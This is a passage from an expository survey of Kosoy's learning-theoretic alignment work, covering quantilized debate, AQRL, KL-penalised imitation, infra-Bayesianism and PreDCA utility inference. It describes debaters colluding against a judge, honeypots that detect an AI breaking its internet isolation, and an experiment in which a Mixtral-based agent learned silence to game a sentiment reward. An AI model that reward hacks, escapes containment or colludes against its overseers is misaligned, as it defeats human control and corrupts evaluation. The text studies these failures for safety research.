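The hardest part is choosing q. If it is too large, the debaters are too weak to help with Kosoy's intended task of finding a way to protect the world from unaligned AI, and if it is too small, they become dangerous. Kosoy expects a safe range to exist because describing such a plan should take less optimisation than breaking a human mind. She adds that if solving alignment is not easier than breaking a human mind, the situation is hopeless anyway.

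AQD looks for this range by letting the debates set their own strength:

1. The designers choose a decreasing sequence of values for q, starting with one that is certainly safe. The gaps must be small enough not to skip the useful range.
2. At each value, the AI systems debate whether moving to the next value is a good idea.
3. If the judge decides that it is, the next debate uses the smaller q. The process stops at the first "no".
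4. The AI systems then debate the real question at the value they have reached.

Running every debate might take too long, so Kosoy suggests training a system to predict the outcomes. A verdict is much easier to predict than everything a person might say. The predictor would answer only when confident, and would predict only what would happen if it made no prediction. Kosoy also wanted to base it on a physicalist prior, but later noted that this would not work.

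Quantilized debaters might also cooperate against the judge, because they are not exact opponents. Kosoy would either design them to rule this out or have one AI search for an equilibrium between the two sides.

Kosoy proved no theorem about AQD. Her argument depends on the assumption that good answers are easier to find than bad answers that hold up even after an opponent points out all their flaws. As evidence, she says that nobody worries about human researchers accidentally producing such a deceptive plan for AI safety, and that it is hard to imagine them doing so even on purpose. The assumption also supports the calibration. A debater who wants to stop can win by presenting a plan that is already better than continuing.

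A commenter replied that the main difficulty is defining the utility and the base distribution, and keeping both open to revision, rather than choosing q. The commenter's reason was that optimisation pushes a system into situations where the stated utility no longer means what its designers intended. Kosoy answered that the judge's ruling is well defined and that concrete proposals exist for the base distribution, while nobody knows how to set q. This specifies what the AI optimises, but whether the ruling still reflects the quality of an answer at a given strength of optimisation depends on the assumption about bad answers.

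A debate also consists of many statements. If the debaters quantilize each one separately, a manipulation spread over several harmless-looking statements could become much more likely than one would expect from the value of q. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests a simple form of quantilized debate in which a judge classifies an image after seeing 4 of its 36 cells. The debaters can mislead this judge by choosing which cells it sees, but the judge doesn't have a human mind that they could overwhelm, so the experiment cannot test Kosoy's main concern.

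### AQRL, a related protocol for building tools

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists a different design, autocalibrating quantilized reinforcement learning (AQRL), among the protocols its theory could help analyse. The AI builds a tool, such as a nanoscale machine, which people then use to protect the world themselves. The task's formal reward leaves out obvious requirements such as not killing anyone.

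AQRL, which does not involve debate, assumes that doing the task as intended is easier than any attack that would score equally well. Kosoy calls this the relative difficulty assumption. The designers specify how much reward a finished tool should earn, and the AI gradually lowers q until it expects to reach that amount. Ordinary security measures help because they make attacks harder, even if they would not stop a superintelligence optimising at full strength.

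Kosoy would test the assumption with honeypots. Suppose the AI is meant to have no internet access. The designers promise it the maximum reward for sending a harmless message to a certain address. Sending the message should be harder than the real task but easier than a serious attack. If the message arrives before the tool is finished, the assumption was false. The AI has by then earned the maximum reward, and at that value of q it has no selection left for an attack, so its remaining actions are random. The designers can stop and reconsider.

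### Staying close to a learned imitator

Taylor's bound compares the AI with its base distribution. If that distribution is only a prediction of the user, the AI can stay close to it and still do things the user never would. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues analyse this problem for the KL divergence penalty that developers commonly use when training language models by reinforcement learning. KL divergence is the average of ln(π/β) over the new policy's behaviour, where π and β are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to the same actions.

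A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), so a budget of 10 nats corresponds to q = 1/22,026. A KL budget is looser because it limits an average rather than each action. With this q, a quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 2%, while an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can raise it to about 76%.

Even a tiny KL divergence from the imitator does not guarantee a small divergence from the user. Suppose the user never presses a certain button, while the imitator presses it with 1% probability. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the user.

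The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior over all computable models of the user. Take any model of the user, and change it so that it behaves identically until some event E that has never happened, and pursues maximum reward afterwards. The change adds about

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(s) + d

bits to the model's program. K(U) and K(E) are the Kolmogorov complexities of the agent's utility function and of the event, s is a number needed in the search for a good policy, and d is a small constant. The changed model therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. No past observation can reduce this ratio, because the two models have made the same predictions.

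Once E happens, an agent can follow the changed models for the rest of its lifetime while adding at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total, or about 14 nats if Δ is 20. These models resemble malign hypotheses, but they don't need to contain scheming inhabitants, because the agent itself seeks out the behaviour that the imitator could not rule out. A quantilizer over whole policies has the same problem when q is below 2^(−Δ).

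More training data helps little. As the imitator sees more kinds of events, the remaining unseen events are more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

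Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent that started from Mixtral, a 2023 language model. The agent played a teacher, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student it talked with. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

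With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent kept silent less consistently.

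With a budget of 10 nats, the agent kept silent after a student said, "I didn't want to bother you." The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would do this, although the budget might seem to guarantee that at least that many would. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent kept silent at least as often, so a small divergence per token offers little reassurance.

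When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. The harm was minor, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The experiment also left part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons other than that it maximises reward. But it does show an optimiser using a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that would be rare in people.

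### Selection with a cautious imitator

Selection can amplify the imitator's errors, whereas plain imitation does not. Stronger selection requires the imitator to be more accurate about things the user almost never does, for which it has the least data.

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. As long as the true model of the user is among the plausible ones, this probability is never higher than the user's own. An agent within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is then also within that budget of the user, and never does anything the user would never do.

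The same reasoning restores Taylor's bound with the real user as the base policy. It may also reduce how often the AI has to ask the user. In the earlier example with three models, the lowest probabilities were 0.6 for action a and 0.1 for action b, and the imitator passed the remaining 30% of decisions to the user. If b has the higher utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 can double b's probability to 0.2, take a the rest of the time, and never ask. The quantilizer still has to ask when the models disagree so much that their lowest probabilities add up to less than q.

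When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator, so the authors could not test the remedy. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the plausible models, but the authors are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit what a superhuman AI can achieve, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

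## Regret when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses

Almost all the guarantees so far depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. The machine with three buttons shows how an agent can fail without it. The agent's two hypotheses were that A is always the good button and that B always is. Suppose that in fact A is good by day and B by night. The agent starts in the daytime, delegates until the advisor presses A, and rules out the second hypothesis. After that it never delegates again, because its only remaining hypothesis implies that A is safe. At nightfall it presses A and destroys the machine, whereas the advisor would have pressed B.

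The bounds for the cautious imitator also fail, because they give no limit when w, the prior probability of the true model, is zero. The imitator's chance of dropping the true model is at most α/w, and the bound on its queries grows with 1/w.

Low regret under every hypothesis also does not protect the agent in worlds outside its hypotheses. In a 2023 assessment of these guarantees, David Matolcsi gives an example with two actions, X and Y, where Y always yields one unit less utility than X. The agent's hypotheses all treat its observations as independent tosses of a coin with some fixed bias. One policy plays Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks. With a fair coin, the policy wastes two steps on average before the pattern breaks, and with a biased coin it wastes at worst slightly more. Its regret therefore vanishes under every hypothesis,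 but in a world where the observations always alternate, it plays Y forever. Adding the alternating sequence to the hypotheses removes this failure, but a similar policy could still fail on some other regular pattern.

### Why a limited agent cannot assume realizability

The world is too large for an agent inside it to simulate. To plan, the agent also needs each of its hypotheses to be simple enough that it can find a good policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that more computing power does not remove the problem. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so they do not include a world containing a second AIXI.

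Two agents of similar size face the same difficulty when they try to predict each other. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution requires all the agents to consult the same special oracle, as if someone had designed them together. An AI and a user who try to predict each other are in much the same position. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, adds the case of an environment that simulates the agent's later actions and treats it better or worse now as a result. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) also connects non-realizable environments to several scenarios that matter for alignment.

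### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem and presented it in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the theory brings some ideas from imprecise probability, a field mostly used by decision theorists and economists, into reinforcement learning. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis about only part of the world is the set of all distributions that agree with it about that part.

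Kosoy (2024) introduces sets of probabilities in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* with a well-known puzzle about two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and win $100 if they are right. Most people value a bet on red and a bet on black equally, but value both less for the second urn than for the first. No single probability can explain this, because one of the two bets on an urn always pays, so together they should be worth $100. A set of probabilities can explain it if people value each bet by its worst case. For example, if the chance of red in the second urn may be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet is worth $40 in the worst case.

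Infra-Bayesian agents judge their choices by this worst case. In the simplest version, a hypothesis H is a set of environments, and the value and regret of a policy π are

V(π, H) = the lowest V(π, μ) for any environment μ in H,

Reg(π, H) = the highest V(π′, H) that any policy π′ achieves − V(π, H).

Researchers picture an adversary, Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst environment that H allows. The sets of environments can be convex without loss of generality, because a mixture of two environments gives the agent an expected value between those of the two, so adding mixtures does not change the worst case.

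If the true environment is in H, the agent gets at least the highest value that any policy can guarantee across H, minus the agent's regret. The agent doesn't need to identify the true environment or be able to simulate it. The true environment can belong to several hypotheses at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them gets nearly the highest value that any of them guarantees.

The agent considers the worst case within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, so its choice can depend on how its uncertainty is divided between them. Suppose a meteor may be about to strike. A long project is worth 1 if the meteor misses and 0 if it hits, while saying goodbye to one's friends is worth 0.1 either way. If a single hypothesis allows both outcomes, the project has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent says goodbye. If the strike and the miss are separate hypotheses, each with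 probability one half, the project has an average value of 0.5, and the agent chooses the project. A hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice if the agent's actions make no difference under it.

The theory also needs a replacement for Bayes' rule. Updating each distribution in a set separately can make the agent abandon a plan it considered best before the observation. Kosoy and Appel generalise the sets to objects called infradistributions, which have an update rule that avoids this. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the rule is equivalent to one Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described in other mathematical terms.

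### Learning only the even-numbered bits

Suppose the agent watches a sequence of bits and, before each one appears, can either guess it or pass. It earns 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 0.6 for passing. The even-numbered bits are always 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model.

Suppose one hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0. The odd bits can then behave in any way, including ways no computer could reproduce. The best worst-case policy is to guess 0 on even bits and pass on odd ones, for a long-run average of 0.8. Now suppose there is a second hypothesis, that every even-numbered bit is 1. The agent can pass on the first two bits, see the second, and then know which hypothesis is false. Compared with an agent that knew from the start, it loses 0.4 once, so its normalised regret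 is less than 0.4 × (1 − γ), whatever the odd bits do. If the odd bits are also always 0, the agent could have earned 1 per step instead of 0.8, but to be sure of noticing this it needs a further hypothesis about the odd bits.

An ideal Bayesian predictor can do part of this without infra-Bayesianism. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a version of the Solomonoff prior learns to predict such even bits even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. It is an open question whether it would also learn the right probability if each even bit were random, with an 80% chance of being 0. The corresponding hypothesis is easy to write down in infra-Bayesianism.

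Partial hypotheses can also rule out some of the failures that Matolcsi described. Suppose that the agent loses 10 each time it observes a 1, and still loses 1 each time it plays Y. A policy plays Y for as long as the 1s fall exactly on the square-free positions, those not divisible by any square number above 1. The hypothesis "every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0" is enough to show that this policy has high regret, even though it does not predict the sequence. If the agent always plays X, the worst that Murphy can do is put a 1 at all the remaining positions, two-thirds of the total, so the agent loses about 6.67 per step. If the agent follows the faulty policy, Murphy can produce the square-free sequence, in which about 61% of the bits are 1s. The agent then loses about 6.08 per step from the 1s and another 1 from playing Y, or 7.08 in all. Its regret is therefore at least 0.41 per step,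 so no policy with vanishing regret can have this fault.

### What researchers have proved

The most detailed results concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and its choices have no lasting effect on the environment. In Kosoy's version, each arm has an unknown set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one distribution from that set each round. Regret over N rounds is N times the highest worst-case value of any arm, minus the total reward the algorithm guarantees.

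For classes of hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret over N rounds grows like √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√N. Like others in a standard family, the algorithm chooses the arm with the best optimistic estimate, so it either does well or learns that the estimate was too high. If there is a gap between the best option and the next best, regret grows only logarithmically. Standard bounds for ordinary bandits, quoted in the thesis, illustrate the difference. With two arms and rewards between −1 and 1, regret over a million rounds is at most about 42,000 in general, and at most about 890 if their average rewards differ by 0.5.

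One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a stable number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the average total and leaves the split open. The algorithm learns the total and approaches the best fixed settings for the worst possible split. The new result covers this case by using a weaker comparator, the best worst-case value instead of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Ordinary bandit theory does not apply because no fixed distribution describes the traffic, and established adversarial bandit theory does not apply because there are infinitely many settings and a small change in one may abruptly change how people drive.

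Appel and Kosoy improved the bound in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). For a linear setting, they reduced it from a multiple of Z²√T to a multiple of Z√T, where T is the number of rounds and Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space. The new bound matches the dependence on dimension in ordinary linear bandits. The number of rounds needed to guarantee average regret below a given level is now proportional to Z² instead of Z⁴, a reduction by a factor of 10,000 when Z is 100. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or observations, but both contain factors for the geometry of the hypotheses that can be large.

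In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies prediction without actions. The learner may name several possible labels for each item. Its prediction is correct if it includes the true label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the example with the bits, the correct predictions would be {0} for even positions and {0, 1} for odd ones. Predicting {0, 1} everywhere would be a mistake at every even position. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N predictions is constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. The learner's error rate can be guaranteed to approach zero only in the first two cases.

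None of these results covers an agent whose actions change its later situation. Kosoy has also proved that an agent can learn any class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses with finitely many states, provided it can always get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. This setting is closer to a general agent's, but it excludes traps, and regret that vanishes in the limit can still be very large over a realistic lifetime. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists extending the bandit bounds to full reinforcement learning as an open direction, along with determining how much computation the bandit problems require. Much of the later work is explanatory. The latest entries in *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of LessWrong posts, date from December 2025 and include one by Gelb on environments that predict the agent's policy.

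### Guessing passwords and planning around traps

Two obstacles remain even if the true environment is among the hypotheses. The first is the password environment described at the beginning, where the agent needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to find an n-bit password. Russo and Van Roy showed that regret in bandit problems grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned. The counterpart here would be a regret bound that is polynomial in the environment's complexity and diameter (the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other) and grows more slowly than the number of steps.

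A password example shows why no such bound is possible. For a 40-bit password, complexity and diameter are both about 40. Suppose the regret bound were 40 × 40 × √N, which is 1.6 billion over a trillion steps. Each attempt takes 40 steps, so the agent can try 25 billion of the 1.1 trillion possible passwords and has about a 2% chance of success. Its expected regret is therefore close to a trillion, some 600 times the bound. A bound with higher powers of 40 would still fail for longer passwords, since 2ⁿ outgrows any power of n. A realistic bound must therefore depend on something else, such as how easily the agent can get information, for instance from an advisor who knows the password and types it once.

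The second obstacle is that traps make planning intractable. For example, an agent might have to set 100 switches on a machine one after another, without going back. The machine has one of several hundred known faults, but the agent doesn't know which. Each fault destroys the machine unless at least one of three particular switches is set correctly, for instance switch 4 on, switch 9 off or switch 12 on. If the agent knew the fault, it would only have to set one switch correctly.

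If the machine could be repaired after a failure, the agent would need at most two attempts, one with every switch on and one with every switch off, because for any fault, one of these satisfies at least one condition. But if failure is permanent, the agent must find a single arrangement that covers as many faults as possible. Deciding whether one arrangement covers them all is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. An agent that could efficiently compute the Bayes-optimal policy for such machines could therefore efficiently solve every problem in NP. In environments without traps, an agent can first learn which hypothesis is true and then plan for that one alone.

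Infra-Bayesianism does not help with traps, because an ordinary environment is a set with one member, so the example of two actions with opposite permanent effects still applies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests looking for good approximation algorithms, or starting from actions already known to be safe and using them to discover others. In the second approach, regret would be measured against the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent can discover. This is a modest standard, and with a rich set of hypotheses an agent could at best approximately identify new safe actions.

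### Matolcsi's criticism and Kosoy's reply

In February 2023, Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and a technical analysis of the theory's guarantees. In the analysis, he concluded that the guarantees proved so far were rather weak, but that the theory plausibly brought researchers closer to solving the problem.

His main objection follows from the use of the worst case. Suppose again that each 1 gives the agent a loss of 10, and that its policy is to play Y while the observations alternate. If the hypotheses leave the observations entirely open, Murphy would never choose the alternating sequence, because the agent's average loss would be only 6 per step (5 from the 1s and 1 from playing Y), compared with 10 under a constant stream of 1s. The policy therefore has no regret, even though it loses a unit unnecessarily at every step in a world that happens to alternate.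 In Matolcsi's everyday version, someone has learned that a hot stove always burns their hand. If the rest of the world then turns out unexpectedly pleasant, an infra-Bayesian regret bound no longer guarantees that they will keep away from the stove.

Matolcsi also shows that choosing the best policy for a given prior may not help. Suppose that playing Y has no effect on the observations, but they repeatedly contain a Morse code message promising a long run of 0s if the agent plays Y until step 1,000. When the promise fails, a new message contains an apology and a larger promise for playing Y until step 10,000. With a contrived prior, the agent gives each new promise a probability of at least one half. Matolcsi calculates that it keeps complying for about 18% of its horizon 1/(1 − γ). Those steps carry about 16% of the lifetime's discounted weight, so the loss does not vanish as γ approaches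 1, even though none of the hypotheses contains a permanent trap. Both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents can fail in this way.

Kosoy agreed that a regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, and gave a simpler example. An agent loses 1 if it sees one observation and nothing if it sees another, and it loses a further 0.1 if it takes a pointless action. An agent that takes the pointless action only after the second observation is still optimal in the worst case, because Murphy always chooses the first. But she argued that natural algorithms would not behave this way. They follow the best policy for some hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence, so they touch the stove only if that would help under such a hypothesis.

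She then looked for a stronger formal requirement that would forbid the waste. The difficulty was that a general hypothesis and a more specific version of it can both be true, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be certain that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it may have to keep testing it occasionally. Matolcsi accepted that the problem might be unavoidable, but still found it strange that an agent could lose a guarantee about something it had already learned because it was lucky elsewhere. The objection matters for alignment because users would want an AI to avoid needless harm in ordinary circumstances as well as in the worst ones. In *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi also mentions a separate argument that the theory leads to a "monotonicity principle",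 which matters mainly for its physicalist extension.

### Byrnes's criticism of the method

Steven Byrnes questions whether proofs of this kind will carry over to the algorithms that eventually make AI powerful. He doesn't object to starting from a criterion, since researchers who prove something desirable about an algorithm have also found a criterion, and those who start from a criterion usually have some algorithm in mind. His doubt comes from the content of regret-bound proofs in computer science, which read like ordinary statistics and never mention an AI that tampers with its reward or misapplies its goals after its picture of the world changes. Kosoy expects a good enough bound to exclude such failures automatically, because they would lower the AI's score.

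Byrnes thinks the proofs will have to deal with these failures directly. Suppose a type of AI always misapplies its goals when it acquires new concepts, unless its designers add a special mechanism. Then a theorem can guarantee low regret only for versions with that mechanism, and its proof must show why the mechanism works.

Byrnes also doubts that the Bayesian picture fits. An agent that keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts their probabilities isn't trying to achieve anything while it learns, so the learning itself poses little danger. But he suspects that such an agent would remain far below human level, because he thinks new ideas come from systems that pursue goals in their own thinking. He doubts timeline-driven learning for the same reason. He argues that human brains certainly pursue goals in this way and that deep neural networks might. Producing a good set of hypotheses would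 then be almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI safe.

Byrnes also considers a more charitable reading, in which the Bayesian agent is only a benchmark. Researchers could prove theorems about it and then measure how far other algorithms fall short. Kosoy replied that she was making a stronger claim, that any reasonable learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. She believes this includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or the rate at which regret vanishes. She cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues as an early lead. It showed that three-layer networks can learn everything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth components can express.

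Much depends on what counts as a "natural" prior. The policy that fails on alternating observations has vanishing regret for a simple prior over coins, so having such a prior is not enough to make an algorithm trustworthy. Kosoy's reply gives a reason to expect that theorems about Bayesian regret will apply to real systems once someone identifies their priors. It doesn't settle whether anyone can identify those priors without first understanding the goal-directed thinking that worries Byrnes.

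Byrnes was also unsure whether infra-Bayesianism was the right way to handle non-realizability. He thought it might prove computationally intractable and preferred an approach based on prediction markets, which also allows hypotheses to cover only part of the world and which he considered closer to how the brain works. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that she does not see how the alternatives she discusses there could provide infra-Bayesianism's treatment of environments that respond to the agent's policy itself, or the physicalist extension that PreDCA relies on.

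## PreDCA: inferring a utility function from behaviour

An AI can have low regret by the user's utility function only if it has evidence of what that function is. In the protocols described so far, the user provides this evidence while the AI is running, through actions the AI watches or through answers and reports. The AI could corrupt this evidence by manipulating the user or tampering with the channel. In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, which needs no such channel. The AI looks in its model of the world for agents that could have prevented it from existing, picks out the user among them, infers the user's utility function and acts to maximise it.

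The AI starts from the user's whole policy, including what the user would do in situations that never arise. It then infers the utility function that best accounts for this policy.

### Scoring candidate utility functions

An agent probably has a certain utility function if the function is simple and the agent serves it unusually well. Kosoy puts a number on each condition. Let ξ be a prior over policies, and let P(U) be the probability that a policy drawn from ξ would do at least as well by U as the agent's own policy does. The comparison replaces the agent's policy and keeps the rest of the world fixed. The agency measure is

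g(U) = −log₂ P(U).

If one policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent's own, g is 10. The score of a candidate U is g(U) − K(U), where K(U) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Kosoy also gives the rule as a probability:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(U).

The two versions agree. Since P(U) = 2^(−g(U)), the right-hand side equals 2^(g(U) − K(U)), so the score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability, up to an additive constant that is the same for every candidate. A candidate whose score is ten bits higher than another's is 1,024 times as probable.

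Suppose an agent chooses twenty times between a red and a green fruit and always takes the red one, while under ξ each choice is a fair coin toss. The scores below use assumed description lengths.

| Candidate utility | K(U) | P(U) | g(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fruit is good | 8 | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 12 |
| Red is good until step 1,000, then green | 20 | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 0 |
| All fruit is equally good | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
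| Green fruit is good | 8 | 1 | 0 | −8 |

The rule does not require the agent to be optimal, and a comparison with quantilization explains why. A quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q of ξ makes each policy it keeps 1/q times as likely as before. It can produce the agent's policy only if q is at least P(U), so the best-fitting value of q is P(U) itself, which multiplies the policy's prior probability by 1/P(U). In effect, the rule treats the agent as a quantilizer of unknown strength and credits each candidate with the strength that fits best. (A strict Bayesian would average over the possible strengths instead.)

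### A utility function that fits too well

The penalty K(U) is meant to exclude absurd goals. For example, a table perfectly satisfies a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but such a function would have to contain a complete description of the table, so the penalty on it is large. A reader of an early summary of PreDCA pointed out that whether the penalty is large enough depends on the prior ξ.

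If an agent makes 1,000 binary choices by a policy describable in 200 bits, the utility function "act exactly like this agent" has a complexity of about 200 bits, since it has to contain the policy and little else. Under a uniform prior, only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does as well as the agent's by this utility function, so g is 1,000 and the score is about 800. A natural goal might have a complexity of only 50 bits, but if the agent serves it better than all but one policy in 2³⁰⁰, g is 300 and the score is only 250.

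No natural goal can do better than the exact copy by more than a few bits. Suppose N of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies do at least as well as the agent's under some utility function U. We can then describe the agent's policy by giving U and the policy's rank among all policies under U. This takes about K(U) + log₂ N bits, which cannot be less than 200, the length of the policy's shortest description. Since g(U) = 1,000 − log₂ N, the difference g(U) − K(U) is at most about 800.

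The uniform prior would be even worse for a human user. Fifty binary observations allow about 10¹⁵ possible histories, and a policy specifies a response to each one. The number of responses soon exceeds the number of bits needed to describe a brain. The AI would then conclude that the user's only wish is to behave exactly as they do, and serving that wish would give it no reason to cure the user's illness.

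A simplicity prior changes the result by giving a policy of K bits a weight of about 2^(−K), so the agent's own policy has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. Because that policy always does as well as itself, P(U) is at least 2⁻²⁰⁰ and g is at most about 200 for every candidate. The exact copy has a complexity of about 200, so it scores about 0. A 50-bit goal could score up to 150 if no program shorter than the agent's serves it as well.

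But with ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, some shorter program usually does as well as the agent. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program can try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of choices and output the best one. If the code for this search takes 30 bits, a program of about 80 bits is optimal for the 50-bit goal. The goal's g is then at most about 80, and its score at most about 30, however well the agent pursues it.

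Kosoy had met this difficulty in earlier notes on goal-directed behaviour, where she proposed a complexity measure that adds a penalty for the time and memory needed to produce and run the agent to a program's length. The measure uses the logarithm of time, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing down n bits. The exhaustive search above would then add roughly 1,000 bits and no longer lower the score. This fits the intuition that a goal can be much easier to state than to achieve. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays well needs either a lot of stored knowledge or a lot of calculation. In such cases a goal explains behaviour more briefly than any direct description would.

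### Preferences and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that simplicity cannot reveal what an irrational agent wants. They divide a policy into a reward function, which represents the agent's preferences, and a planner, which turns preferences into actions and may contain any bias. Human planners do have systematic biases, such as an exaggerated aversion to losses, so one cannot simply assume an optimal planner with some random noise. But many pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour. Three of them are especially troublesome:

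- a planner that carries out the policy by rote, with a reward that is always zero;
- a rational planner whose reward is for following the policy;
- a planner that does the opposite of what its reward recommends, with the true reward reversed.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 200 bits. The rote planner and the reward for obedience each add perhaps five bits. The true pair must also generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than 200 bits, and it may be longer because it also separates the person's wishes from their mistakes. If it has 230 bits, a simplicity prior gives it about 33 million (2²⁵) times less weight than the rote planner. The reversed pair is only slightly more complex than the true one, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's wishes from their opposite. An AI that adopted the reversed reward would have the highest possible regret.

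Kosoy draws the opposite conclusion in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and her rule avoids all three pairs. It credits a candidate utility function only to the extent that the agent serves it better than other policies would, so the planner can't be arbitrary. A reward of zero gets no credit, as with "all fruit is equally good" earlier. The reversed reward gets none either, because nearly every policy serves it at least as well as the agent does. Under a suitable simplicity prior, the reward for obedience loses as many bits for its complexity as it gains in credit. Discussing such contrived rewards with another researcher, Kosoy explained that in her framework a policy counts as intelligent only if it is much more complex than the utility function that accounts for it.

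This answers Armstrong and Mindermann by adding an assumption they left out, that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The assumption is plausible, but it goes beyond simplicity and doesn't solve the problem of systematic bias. Suppose a user habitually puts off unpleasant work. Adding "delay is good" to the candidate utility function might add 15 bits to its complexity and raise g by 40, because policies that match the habit are harder to find. The amended function would then score 25 bits higher under the rule, and the AI would help the user procrastinate.

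Kosoy's view of irrationality suggests a possible solution. She observes that people recognise their irrational behaviour as irrational and change it when they learn about it, unless it is too minor to bother with. She therefore attributes it to limited computation or information, errors that shrink as an agent improves, or noise, rather than to the person's preferences. The AI's evidence includes what the user would do after reading a book about procrastination. If the user would try to stop procrastinating, a utility function that rewards delay fits their whole policy less well than it fits the habit. But some people would read the book and carry on as before, and the rule may still misread their wishes.

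### ADAM, a measure of agency for any policy

In 2023 Kosoy replaced g with the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which assigns a single number to any policy. It looks for the goals and beliefs that best make sense of the policy. The beliefs take the form of a Solomonoff prior, which depends on a choice of universal machine M, in effect the programming language in which the lengths of hypotheses are measured. The measure, which Kosoy calls tentative, is

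g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility, measured by U under the prior that M defines, is at least that of π. The first term is large if only complex policies do as well as π. The second term, which is subtracted, is the combined complexity of the goals and beliefs. With a simplicity prior, PreDCA's g depends on the total weight of the policies that do at least as well as π, while ADAM uses only the simplest of them. Kosoy also considered versions that use total weights and did not know whether all the versions agree up to a constant.

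By this definition, a policy that no program can match has an infinite score, and Kosoy lists AIXI as the standard case. A computable policy scores at most about its own complexity, because a program for the policy itself does equally well. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A random list of 1,000 actions takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but no goal shorter than the list accounts for it, so its score is near zero. The scores of computable policies have no upper limit, because if no program serves a goal perfectly, then for any given length, some program serves it better than every shorter program.

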